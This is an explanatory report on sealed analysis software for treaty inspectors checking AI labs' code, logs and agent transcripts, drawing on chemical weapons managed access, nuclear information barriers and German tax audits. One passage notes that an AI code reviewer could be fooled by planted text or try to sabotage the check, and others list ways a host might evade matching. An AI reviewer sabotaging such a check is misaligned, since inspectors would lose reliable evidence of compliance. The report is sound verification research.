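# Sealed analysis software and inspector queries on AI lab systems

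## What inspectors want to learn from a lab's records, and what the lab wants to keep

Sealed analysis software is a program that two parties who distrust each other approve together and secure so that neither can alter it alone. It runs on records that only one of them may read, and it releases only an answer of an agreed kind. It is relevant to AI governance because some researchers want states to halt certain kinds of AI research by treaty, and a state that signed would want to know whether the others were complying. Much of the evidence would be in AI companies' code and computer logs, in the same files as their trade secrets.

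The *host* is the lab under inspection, together with the state responsible for it. The *inspector* is the person or body that an agreement entitles to check the host's compliance. *Restricted research* is AI research that the agreement prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of such an agreement. It would limit research as well as computer chips because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a cap on chips alone would become less effective each year.

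No inspection regime of this kind exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement is lacking. There is some interest in the tools. Amodo reports, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways of pacing automated AI development. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but that is much less than a right to inspect. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the White House's terms for AI companies that same month as to press ahead and police themselves.

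The nearest current arrangement is a domestic one, in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. For checks between states, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

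### The records and the secrets in them

Five kinds of record matter most to an inspector who wants to know what research a lab has done.

| Record | What an inspector could learn | What else the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository: every version of the lab's programs, with who changed what and when | Whether anyone wrote an implementation of a prohibited method | The lab's own algorithms, most of them irrelevant to the rule |
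| Training configuration: the settings file for one training run | Which method the run used, and at what scale | The recipe: model size, data mixture, settings that took months of trials to find |
| Experiment log: measurements and notes from a run | What the researchers were testing | Which ideas worked, and which failed |
| Cluster job record: the entry for one task on the lab's pooled chips | Who used how many chips, when and for how long | The size of the chip stock, the lab's priorities, the likely date of its next model |
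| AI agent transcript: the instructions, actions and output of an AI system doing programming or research | Research that no human wrote down | Plans, code excerpts and sometimes customers' data |

Agent transcripts are the newest kind of record, and they are becoming more important. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI already writes a majority of the code at frontier labs. An inspector who read only what employees had written would therefore miss much of the work.

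*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, and training and user data as the industry's highly sensitive information. A check on research can mostly avoid examining the weights, but it has to cover the algorithms because the rule is about them. An inspector can count missiles without learning how the guidance system works, but to find out whether a training method is new, an inspector has to examine the method or have something else examine it.

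Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a transparency-security tradeoff in which a state must reveal enough to show that it complies, but what it reveals may make it less secure. They note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because effective checks would have required gathering information on civilian biotechnology, potentially including trade secrets. The tradeoff's severity depends partly on how much extraneous information is revealed along with the relevant fact. A sealed program is attractive because a mechanism that showed compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the tradeoff.

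Inspectors' promises of confidentiality might do little to protect a lab's secrets. The draft agreement requires its technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can reach its own verdict. The rival government would therefore learn whatever inspectors learn from an American or Chinese lab. An inspector who has read one lab's training code could also be working for its competitor a year later. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari expect AI inspectors to be people the industry would gladly hire. By their figures, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

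### What an inspector would check

Under the draft agreement, a developer would have to report any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations before it began, with all of its code and data. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For runs in between, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the work in writing, after verifying that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the building. That rule protects large files well, but it doesn't stop an inspector from memorizing an idea such as a new training algorithm, which may fit in a paragraph.

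The research ban is harder to check than the approved list because it covers work of any size. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight target covert projects (whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations), twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five monitor the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit, and he says several of the mechanisms are not ready to use.

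AI-assisted code review ranks first of the twelve measures for declared organisations, which are ordered by an informal weighing of costs and benefits. An AI system would screen all of an organisation's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, for signs of restricted research. It might report only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm, and keep proprietary details from the human inspectors. Developers already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws in their code, and Scher thinks some of these could be adapted.

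He names two difficulties. Outside inspectors must be able to verify that the right review happens every time it should. The reviewing AI must also do the job well, which means it must have the necessary skill, not be fooled by text planted in the code, and not try to sabotage the check itself. Better models help with the skill, but they don't help an inspector verify that the host ran a particular review on the real code.

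The idea is a little older than Scher's catalogue. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart described AI systems that would do a large amount of work with sensitive data and then output only a non-sensitive result. They rated the idea's feasibility as medium and put it one to four years away, but warned that models at the time might not be trustworthy enough.

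Checking records only covers organisations that inspectors know about, and improving the program can't change that. Scher considers automated methods such as code review the best way to monitor declared organisations, and secret data centres the most difficult challenge, partly because some research needs little computing power. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A cluster that small is effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones takes more chips, which are more likely to be in a monitored building.

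A sealed program can therefore support the claim that a lab's declared records contain no restricted research, but not the claim that no restricted research took place. Harack and colleagues explain that inspection usually starts from the narrower claim because a state can show an inspector what it has but cannot directly show that it has no hidden team. Inspectors work from declarations and look separately for omissions. They can also check how much chip time the declared work accounts for, since chips are finite and the more time it accounts for, the less remains for anything else.

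### One quarter at an example lab

Suppose an agreement prohibits research on decentralised training, in which many separate sites train a single model together. The draft agreement restricts this method because it would let developers work outside monitored facilities. A lab covered by the agreement ran 100,000 jobs on its cluster between January and March. Nearly all were routine, but ten tested the prohibited method.

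Under full disclosure, the host hands over every record, which gives the inspector the best chance of following up anything odd and noticing a violation that nobody had thought to ask about. The host gives up the secrecy of a quarter's research. The inspector may still miss violations, because reading every record at five minutes a job would take more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of one person's working time. A random sample of 1,000 jobs has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten violating jobs. The inspector would have to read about 26,000 jobs to raise that chance to 95%.

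A bare declaration is a statement, signed by a director, that no job broke the rule. It places almost no burden on the host, but the inspector has to take it on trust. Scher's catalogue includes a stronger version, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign independently. He considers it cheap to implement but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. If the truth comes out, prosecutors can at least use the false signed statement as evidence.

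*Managed access*, a practice used in chemical weapons inspections, lies between the two. The host may shield sensitive matters but must still show that it complies. A lab might let an inspector read selected files on its premises with passages blacked out. Sealed analysis software is a form of managed access in which a program reads the files instead of the inspector.

The inspector then uses *queries*. A query is a question about the host's records, together with the rule for computing its answer. For the example lab, the question might be whether any job in the quarter ran code for decentralised training, and the rule would state which features of a job's code and configuration make it a match. The inspector receives a *compliance answer*: "no" if no job matches, "yes" if at least one does, and "unsure" if a record is missing or the program cannot classify it. The program reads all 100,000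 jobs, so it cannot miss the ten offending jobs through sampling. The host reveals nothing about its research except what the answer implies.

A one-word answer gives the inspector no reasons, and a small error rate can make it useless. If the program flags one in every 10,000 innocent jobs, it will wrongly flag about ten a quarter, as many as there are guilty ones, and a fully compliant lab will get a "yes" practically every time. For such a lab to pass 19 quarters out of 20, the program may wrongly flag no more than about one job in two million. No one should expect that accuracy from an AI reviewer reading unfamiliar research code. A workable arrangement would need a second step for flagged jobs, and Scher suggests that automated methods protect privacy by default and escalate to human review only when necessary. The host's exposure then depends heavily on how often jobs are escalated.

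### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A host that knows a query is coming can edit the records beforehand. Three standard cryptographic tools make later changes to a record detectable.

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a well-designed formula, nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash or recover a file from its hash. A *digital signature* is a number that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the keyholder signed that exact message.

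A *commitment* uses a hash to bind the lab to its records before they are checked. Every evening the example lab takes that day's job records, about 1,100 of them, adds a long random number, computes a hash of the records and number together, and gives the signed hash to the inspector. The inspector learns nothing about the jobs from the hash, and the random number stops the inspector from testing guesses about their contents against it. In April the sealed program reads the records and random numbers, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the ones the inspector holds. If someone deleted or rewrote a job record after the lab handed over that day's hash, the two hashes for that day won't match.

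Scher mentions a similar arrangement for source code: a cryptographically signed ledger of the organisation's code, kept for later audit. Neither tool shows that a record was true when the lab made it. A job that was never logged produces no mismatch, and neither does one that a researcher logged under a false description. Hashes also can't establish *completeness*, which means that the records shown are all the relevant records that exist.

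### What has to hold for an answer to count

The inspector can rely on a "no" from the program about the example lab only if six parts of the arrangement are sound, because a host that wants to cheat can exploit a flaw in any one of them. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that, in verification generally, a violator who wants to avoid detection will pick the route where detection is least likely.

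The check has to match the rule. If it counts only jobs that ran at several sites, it will miss a researcher who imitates distant sites inside one building by slowing the connections between machines. The program has to carry out that check and do nothing else, whether it uses fixed rules or an AI model as auditor. The computer has to run the approved program, not a substitute that always prints "no". One possible way to ensure this is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. The records also have to be real and complete.

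The two remaining parts, the answer and the choice of question, affect both the host's secrets and the inspector's confidence. The answer has to give the inspector enough to act on while revealing little else, but every extra detail that helps an inspector judge a "yes" also reveals something about the lab's research. An inspector with a free choice of questions could ask about one technique after another until the answers together described the lab's methods. If the host can veto questions, or knows months ahead which ones are coming, it can arrange its work so that the answer is always "no".

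## Arms control instruments that show only the agreed result

Chemical weapons inspectors already use an instrument that records everything in a sample but shows them only the part their treaty covers. Nuclear weapons laboratories have designed similar devices for checking warheads. The chemical instrument is probably the best guide to what inspectors lose under such a restriction, because they have used it in real inspections.

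### Managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, took effect in 1997. Its Verification Annex provides for managed access during challenge inspections, which a member state can demand at short notice if it suspects another of a violation. Paragraph 48 of Part X lists measures the host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The second column of the table gives a rough equivalent in an AI lab.

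| What the host may do | Rough equivalent in an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Move unrelated documents out of the folders under inspection |
| Cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers | Black out passages in a file |
| Log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data | Keep inspectors away from every screen |
| Restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals or their breakdown products | Restrict a program to reporting whether listed methods are present |
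| Use *random selective access*, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter | Let inspectors choose a set number of code repositories or jobs |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site | Let one named inspector read a flagged file |

The list is open-ended. Paragraph 13 of the Confidentiality Annex goes further and lets states take any measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they meet their obligations to demonstrate compliance.

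That condition keeps managed access from becoming a right to refuse. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. If it has covered a machine, for example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway. The host may not use confidentiality to hide a violation. The inspectors, in turn, should start with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable, collect only facts that bear on the suspected violation, and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant.

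No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, although the UK and others have held practice ones. So nobody knows how managed access would work between states that seriously suspect each other. The managed access rules also apply to routine visits to plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, and restricted sample analysis has become a regular part of some routine inspections.

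### An analyser that hides most of what it finds

The standard instrument for identifying chemicals is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. In the chromatograph, gas carries the vaporised sample through a long, narrow column. Compounds take different times to pass through, so they come out one after another, and a graph of the output over time (a *chromatogram*) has a peak for each. The mass spectrometer then ionises each compound and breaks it into fragments, separates the fragments by mass and counts them, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) describes. The resulting pattern, a *mass spectrum*, serves as a fingerprint that software can compare with a library of known compounds.

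In an unrestricted analysis, the chromatogram of a sample from a factory's process line may show the ingredients, intermediate products and impurities. A competitor's chemist could work out much of the recipe from these.

Before the treaty took effect, its preparatory commission determined that inspectors needed equipment that would identify and record the chemicals relevant to an inspection without displaying or recording anything else. *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* (McGuire and Martin, 1996) describes work, then unfinished, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to meet this requirement.

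Their routine, MASK, ran on top of an existing analysis program and never showed the analyst the full chromatogram. Its library contained about 70 spectra, all of compounds related to chemical weapons. MASK divided the chromatogram into five-minute windows and compared every peak above a minimum height with the library. If a peak's match coefficient reached 0.75, the routine shaded that window. The analyst could then open the window and see that stretch of the chromatogram, the spectrum of the matching peak and the compound's name.

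In a test on soil that had contained the nerve agent VX, the routine identified VX and, in the next window, one of its breakdown products. That window also contained a peak that matched nothing in the library. The analyst could see the peak but not its spectrum, so the display still revealed a little about an unrelated compound.

MASK did worse in a second test, on a liquid spiked with three known compounds. An ordinary analysis had found all three, but MASK reported no match. The compounds appeared only when the researchers lowered the required coefficient from 0.75 to 0.15, which they noted nobody could do during a real inspection. A large background signal had distorted the spectra. An analyst who can see the chromatogram subtracts the background before making the comparison, but MASK hid the chromatogram, so the background was left in.

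AMDIS (Automated Mass Spectral Deconvolution and Identification System), the program that the OPCW came to use, does this step without a human. Stein's *An Integrated Method for Spectrum Extraction and Compound Identification from GC/MS Data* describes how it works. The software first estimates the noise in the data. It then finds each compound by looking for fragment signals that peak at the same moment, and separates that compound's spectrum from the background and from overlapping compounds. Finally, it scores the cleaned spectrum against the library. Stein developed the method specifically to identify chemical weapons and related compounds, and his tests suggest that it does about as well as conventional analysis. In complex samples, though, some signals can't be reliably assigned to any compound.

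### Restricted mode in use

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the sampling process for American companies in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Where possible, plant staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors split it into eight portions: two for analysis on site, four in reserve for outside laboratories, one for the host and one in joint custody. They calibrate the instrument with a test mixture, install the OPCW's database, and run blank samples before the real ones. The AMDIS software counts a compound as identified if its match score exceeds 80%, and the final result displays only the targeted compound. The instrument can detect whether a chemical is present but cannot measure how much.

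If all sides agree, the host may also run the analysis itself on the plant's own instrument, with AMDIS installed to protect the plant's business information. The bureau said it would generally propose that the plant analyse a sample from the same point beforehand so that American officials could anticipate any problem, which means the host might know the result before the inspectors did.

Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors had taken samples at industrial sites only a few times before an 18-month trial began in July 2006. By July 2014, they had completed 68 sampling missions at plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, the middle of the treaty's three risk categories (Gregg 2014, *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Restricted analysis is therefore an established practice, though not a very frequent one.

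A machine with a restricted display can still store everything it measures. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) therefore also sets rules for the machine itself. The computer that acquires the data may contain no hidden storage. Any memory that survives a loss of power must be able to stay at the inspected site, under the joint custody of the host and the OPCW. The software should be easy to compare with a verified original, and the host must be able to check, when the equipment enters the country, that it suppresses unrelated results. States also have a right to examine each type of equipment well before its use on their territory, and may refuse any item they had no chance to examine.

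### What the analyst loses

An OPCW leaflet on sampling says that restricted mode may prevent analysts from fully characterising a sample, and that the database may not contain the prohibited chemical a plant is making. A restricted instrument would then report no match, just as it would for a sample with no prohibited chemical in it. In unrestricted mode, the analyst could search general chemical libraries, or at least notice a large unexplained peak and ask about it.

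The database is small compared with the number of known chemicals. Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, report that it held more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals, while chemists had registered more than 110 million compounds and sequences since 1993 and were adding about 15,000 a day. Most of these have nothing to do with weapons, and inexact matching offers some protection against close variants. Gregg gives the example of two nerve agents that differ only in the arrangement of four carbon atoms. Their main fragments are identical, so a library containing only one might still flag the other. An entirely new type of agent would be more likely to go unnoticed.

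Some chemicals that the treaty lists can't go through a gas chromatograph. Inspectors test for two of them, ricin (a protein) and saxitoxin (a nerve poison), with disposable kits. Restricted mode also limits which equipment inspectors can use. As of 2014, the OPCW's faster portable devices, including its infrared and Raman spectrometers, were not set up for it.

The OPCW leaflet calls process impurities and false positives the biggest challenge in sampling, since they undermine the credibility of the results and can have serious political consequences. If an on-site result is ambiguous, the inspectors can ask for outside analysis, and at least two independent laboratories then examine the reserved portions of the sample. But US law bars samples taken at American facilities from leaving the country, so an approved American laboratory would have to do this analysis.

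The restriction does not apply in investigations of alleged chemical attacks, where analysts look for any relevant chemical, whether or not the database contains it. Inspectors thus use the limited instrument for routine checks on sites that are probably complying, and have stronger methods available when there is serious evidence of a violation.

### The nuclear information barrier

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem because the object they want to measure is secret. Under the START and New START treaties, American and Russian inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, but the verification rules did not provide for measuring actual warheads. A treaty that limited warheads directly might require such measurements. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray spectrum can help confirm that an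 object is a warhead, but it may also reveal details of the weapon's design.

An *information barrier* takes the measurement and shows only an agreed result. It consists of hardware, software and procedures that separate the classified side, where the data are, from an unclassified display. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, dates the concept to the 1980s and the term to the late 1990s. A barrier must guarantee to the host that no sensitive data get out and assure the inspector that the result comes from authentic and accurate data. Specialists call the host's check of the equipment *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication*. Designers try to keep the device simple, put as few components as possible on the classified side, and block stray signals such as electromagnetic emissions.

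*Information Protection & Information Barriers*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists several dozen technical papers on the subject from 1998 to 2015. They cover designs from several American laboratories, work for the Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a 2011 Livermore study of information barriers for biological weapons inspections. Most of the devices use one of two methods. An *attribute* system tests a measured property against an agreed threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A *template* system compares the object with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine.

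The display can be just a green light for a pass and a red light for a fail. Designers thought this was enough because the host has already declared what the object is, so the inspector only needs to learn whether the measurement supports the declaration, not what the object is made of. The host can also check two lamps much more easily than a screen, which could show far more than the agreed result.

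An instrument that shows inspectors only a single light can still reveal a secret. Reinhardt and colleagues express the ideal barrier as p(X | Y) = p(X), where X is the fact that the host wants to protect and Y is the result that the inspector sees. Under this condition, seeing the result doesn't change the inspector's beliefs about X. The equation holds exactly only if X and Y are statistically independent, which they rarely are when both come from the same measurement.

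The researchers simulated a simple case in which a genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to conceal which. The detector counts gamma rays in one energy band, where the genuine cobalt item averages 1,510 counts per second and the genuine yttrium item averages 1,450. Three fakes average 1,020, 1,700 and 1,750. The barrier displays "Valid" if the count falls within an accepted range and "Invalid" otherwise.

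With a single wide range covering both genuine items, the display could reveal nearly 0.8 bits about the second isotope, out of a possible 1 bit (the information in one fair coin toss). This worst case depends on what the inspector already believes. An inspector who had reason to think the container held either the genuine cobalt item or the fake with too much yttrium could work out the isotope from the display. A narrower range revealed very little about the isotope but still gave the inspector a reasonable amount of information about whether the item was genuine. A design with a separate range around each genuine item leaked heavily at every width. Reinhardt and colleagues caution that these results depend on the particular detector, items and fakes. To judge a barrier, the host therefore has to analyse how the displayed result relates to each secret, rather than count the lights.

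The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, takes an approach closer to the chemical one. Its protocol would let an inspected state restrict radiation measurements and sample analysis to determining whether anything relevant to the inspection is present.

### From samples to source code

Many of the rules for the chemical analyser would suit a sealed program in an AI lab with little change. The host could examine the software in advance, both sides could compare the running copy with an approved original, and the storage could stay in the building. In the Livermore experiment, McGuire and Martin could tell that MASK had missed three compounds only because they knew what was in the sample. Before an inspector relies on a negative result about a lab's code, the two sides could run a similar test by planting examples of prohibited research in realistic records and checking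 whether the program finds them.

The managed access list would need more revision for AI labs. Logging off the computers hides little evidence from a chemical inspector, because most of it is in pipes, tanks and drums. In an AI lab, the computers hold nearly all of the evidence, so a host that logged them off would have few other ways to show that it complied.

Timing is another difference. In a challenge inspection under the OPCW's treaty text, the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to give them access to the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and may search departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. These rules make some sense for chemical production, which needs bulky equipment and can leave residues on it. An AI lab could edit its files in seconds, or an employee could walk out with a drive, so inspectors would need commitments to the records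 made before the inspection began.

The largest difference is in how the matching works. A molecule's mass spectrum follows from its structure, so a factory can't change the spectrum without making a different chemical. But a programmer can rename every variable, spread a method across several files or rewrite it in another language without stopping it from working. A library of prohibited code would catch copies and careless variants, but someone who knew how the matching worked could evade it fairly easily. To recognise the method in any form, the program would have to analyse what the code does.

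Even a program that understood the code perfectly would have to interpret the rule. An agreed test can establish whether a sample contains sarin, but whether a job counts as research on decentralised training, the prohibited method in the example lab, may depend on its purpose and scale. An engineer might split an ordinary training run between two neighbouring buildings because neither has enough chips, using much of the same code as a researcher developing the prohibited method. The parties could settle such cases in advance by writing a narrower rule, at the risk of leaving gaps, or they could let the program make a judgement that one of them may later dispute.

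A list of prohibited methods has the same weakness as the chemical database, because it cannot include a method that nobody outside the lab has heard of. This matters more for AI, since a ban on research is largely meant to stop people from finding new methods. The draft agreement's list of approved techniques, which applies to mid-sized training runs, would cause the opposite error, because the program would flag anything unfamiliar instead of passing it. The inspector would also learn each time the lab had invented something, which is often what the lab most wants to conceal.

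## Audit and tax software run on company systems

Tax officials and financial auditors have analysed companies' electronic records for decades. They have had to settle whose software does the analysis, whose computer it runs on and what the auditor may take away. German tax law offers the clearest comparison with sealed analysis software. It gives auditors three forms of access to a company's data, and in one of them the company runs the auditor's analysis on its own system and shows the auditor the result.

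### Three ways into a German company's books

Since January 2002, section 147(6) of the *Abgabenordnung* (1976), the German tax code, has given tax offices the right during an audit to electronically examine records that a company keeps on computers. The company pays the costs. A third party that holds the data, such as a cloud provider, must give the same access.

The federal finance ministry explains the three forms of access in guidance known as the GoBD (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2019). Officials label them Z1, Z2 and Z3, after *Zugriff*, the German word for access. The ministry amended the guidance in 2024 (*Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen*, 2024) and again in July 2025.

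| Form of access | Who runs the analysis | Software and computer | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1, direct | The auditor | The company's | A read-only view of the records |
| Z2, indirect | The company or its contractor, to the auditor's specifications | The company's | A read-only view of the results |
| Z3, handover | The auditor | The tax authority's, with the audit program IDEA | A copy of the data |

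Suppose an auditor suspects that a wholesaler has claimed some expenses twice. Under Z1, the auditor sits at one of the company's computers and sorts the payments by supplier and amount. Under Z2, the auditor describes the test in writing, and a bookkeeper runs it. Under Z3, the company exports its ledger, and the auditor searches it for duplicates with IDEA, a commercial program that tax offices throughout Germany use. The tax office chooses the form of access and may use more than one in the same audit.

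Each form of access has limits that protect the company's systems. Under Z1, the auditor may not connect remotely, and the company must make sure the auditor can't change anything. Under Z3, the auditor may not download data or copy backups, so the company has to make the export itself. Since the 2024 amendment, it can deliver the export through an online exchange platform as well as on a disk or drive. The tax office must delete the data by the time the tax assessments that follow the audit become final.

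### The company-run analysis as a model for queries

A Z2 request has most of the features of a query to an AI lab. An outside auditor writes the question and specifies how to answer it, the company's machine runs the computation, and the auditor reads the result instead of the whole ledger. The company also sees the request before running it, so it knows what the auditor is trying to find out.

However, Z2 does little to stop the company from cheating, because a bookkeeper who wanted to hide a payment could leave it out of the results. The other two forms of access protect the auditor, since a tax office that doubts a result can demand the full ledger, repeat the test in IDEA and compare the two. An AI inspector could not routinely do the same, because the lab wants to avoid handing over a full copy of its records. The inspector therefore has to be able to trust the first result from the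 sealed analysis software.

Z2 also does not limit how much detail an answer can contain. The auditor can ask for every matching transaction, with names, dates and amounts, and usually needs that detail to work out the tax, whereas a compliance answer reveals far less.

The auditor can't bring a program to a Z2 analysis either. The company only has to use the analysis functions that its system, or its contractor's, already has. Fiscal Solutions' *Reminder*, a summary of the July 2025 amendment, describes the same limit. This limit spares companies from installing unfamiliar software on a live accounting system, but it also prevents the auditor from requesting an analysis that the existing software can't perform. In an AI lab, the same rule would confine inspectors to the lab's own search tools, which weren't designed to find restricted research.

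The German authorities don't approve accounting software in advance, and third-party certificates don't bind them. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen explains that compliance also depends on updates, settings, access rights and whether the company entered complete and correct data. Joint approval of a sealed program would leave similar gaps, because two labs could run identical code with different settings or on different selections of files and get answers that meant different things.

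Recent changes to German law have made it easier to hand over company records to tax auditors. If a tax office requests electronic records when it announces an audit, the company must transfer them in a form that a machine can analyse. The office should then tell the company which subjects it plans to concentrate on, although it may still examine others. An auditor who has a copy of the data can run one test after another without telling the company what the tests are. Auditors therefore have good reason to prefer a copy to asking the company for one result at a time, and inspectors at AI labs would probably prefer it too. An agreement that relied on sealed queries would have to limit when inspectors could demand the underlying records.

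### What a German company may hold back

The right of access covers only records that the law requires the company to keep. The company makes the first selection and has to separate those records from personal data, professional secrets and anything else outside the auditor's remit, for example by restricting the auditor's account or blacking out fields electronically. If the company discloses other data by accident, the tax office may use it.

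The company must give the auditor a description of the tables, fields and links in its system on request, partly so that the tax office can check whether the company classified the data correctly. Germany's finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) also rejects reports if the company has chosen the fields and entries in advance and required records are missing, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. One of its examples is a shop that hands over daily totals from its till but not the individual sales.

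A Z2 result is also a filtered report, but the auditor has specified the filter and can get at the records behind it. If an AI lab chose which jobs a sealed program would read, a "no" result from the program would have the same weakness as the shop's daily totals, however well the program worked.

Companies have gone to the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, over access to their records. Von Engelhardt describes a corporation that blocked several accounts because it considered them irrelevant to tax, and offered printouts of invoices it had stored electronically. In September 2007 the court sided with the tax office, ruling that the company could not withhold individual accounts from its financial ledger and had to make the invoices readable on screen.

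The court was more protective in December 2014, when it ruled that auditors could demand data for their laptops only if they analysed it at the company's premises or in the tax office. Parliament later changed the law, so officials may now process and store the data on mobile computers wherever they are working. A state can loosen a safeguard this way when it inspects its own companies, but in an agreement between states, a host would want safeguards that the other side couldn't change alone.

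KPMG's *Obligation to disclose emails in tax audits* reports a later case in which the court required a company to produce tax-relevant emails on request, but not a complete journal of its emails. The company again decides first which emails are relevant. This protects unrelated correspondence but leaves the auditor without an index that could show whether any relevant emails are missing. An inspector at an AI lab would face the same problem with research documents and agent transcripts.

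### Penalties and missing data

A company that fails to give a tax office access to its data risks a fine of €2,500 to €250,000. The tax code has a separate procedure for general lack of cooperation. The tax office can issue a formal demand six months after announcing an audit, and the company must normally meet it within a month. If it misses the deadline, it owes €75 a day for up to 150 days, or €11,250 at most.

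Large companies can face a surcharge of up to €25,000 a day for the same period, or €3.75 million in total. The code assumes that a surcharge may be necessary if a company's annual revenue reached €12 million, or its group's reached €120 million, in one of the years under audit. For a frontier AI lab, even the full surcharge would be a minor expense, not much more than one of its best-paid engineers earns in a year.

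The effect on the company's evidence may matter more. A German tax office normally has to base the tax on the company's own books if they meet the legal requirements. Under section 158(2), this rule does not apply to the extent that the company fails to supply its data through a legally prescribed digital interface. The tax office can then estimate the company's income, and the company may pay more tax than if it had cooperated.

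An AI inspector could not use missing logs to estimate how much restricted research a lab had done. But the parties could agree in advance how to treat missing data. For instance, they could count each job without a readable record as "unsure" and let the inspector follow up on any quarter with more than a few such jobs. Without such a rule, a lab with something to hide would do better to lose its records than to let the program read them.

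### Standard audit files

Accounting systems arrange their data differently, so auditors need a long time to analyse an export. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format in its *Guidance for the Standard Audit File – Tax* (2005). The file contains ledger entries, customer and supplier details, invoices and payments in a fixed structure. Accounting software companies write the export function, the company being audited runs it, and tax officials analyse the file with their own tools. Portugal introduced a version in 2008. Poland began to require one in 2016 and had large companies send a file of their value-added tax records every month.

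The standard file gives a company's secrets no technical protection. Officials see individual transactions, including who the company's customers are and what they pay, and the company relies on tax secrecy laws to keep this information from competitors. National law also settles disputes about the file's contents. In Germany, which has its own formats, the tax office can require a company to resubmit data that are incomplete or wrong.

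Standardisation has taken a long time even for bookkeeping. Germany mandates formats for payroll data and electronic tills. For other data, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen offers a voluntary standard in which each export comes with a machine-readable description of its tables and fields. Deloitte's *Digital tax audit* dates the legal basis for a uniform accounting interface to January 2023, 21 years after tax offices gained the right to electronic access. A discussion draft would have given companies and software suppliers three years to adopt the interface. Deloitte warns that companies would have to adapt or replace any system that couldn't produce the required export.

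### Auditors' scripts and embedded modules

Financial auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders. They use general-purpose programs such as IDEA, or write short database scripts, to find duplicate payments, gaps in invoice numbers and entries posted at odd hours. The company's staff often run the script and send the auditor the output. The auditor usually sees individual entries and must keep them confidential under contracts and professional rules.

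A company could alter the output before sending it, so auditors have to test what they receive. AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who relies on information from the company to test either the accuracy and completeness of that information or the company's controls over them. One simple test is to add up the entries in the file and compare the sum with the total in the accounts. If a company refuses access, auditors can decline to give its accounts a clean opinion, which few companies with outside investors can do without, but they can't fine it.

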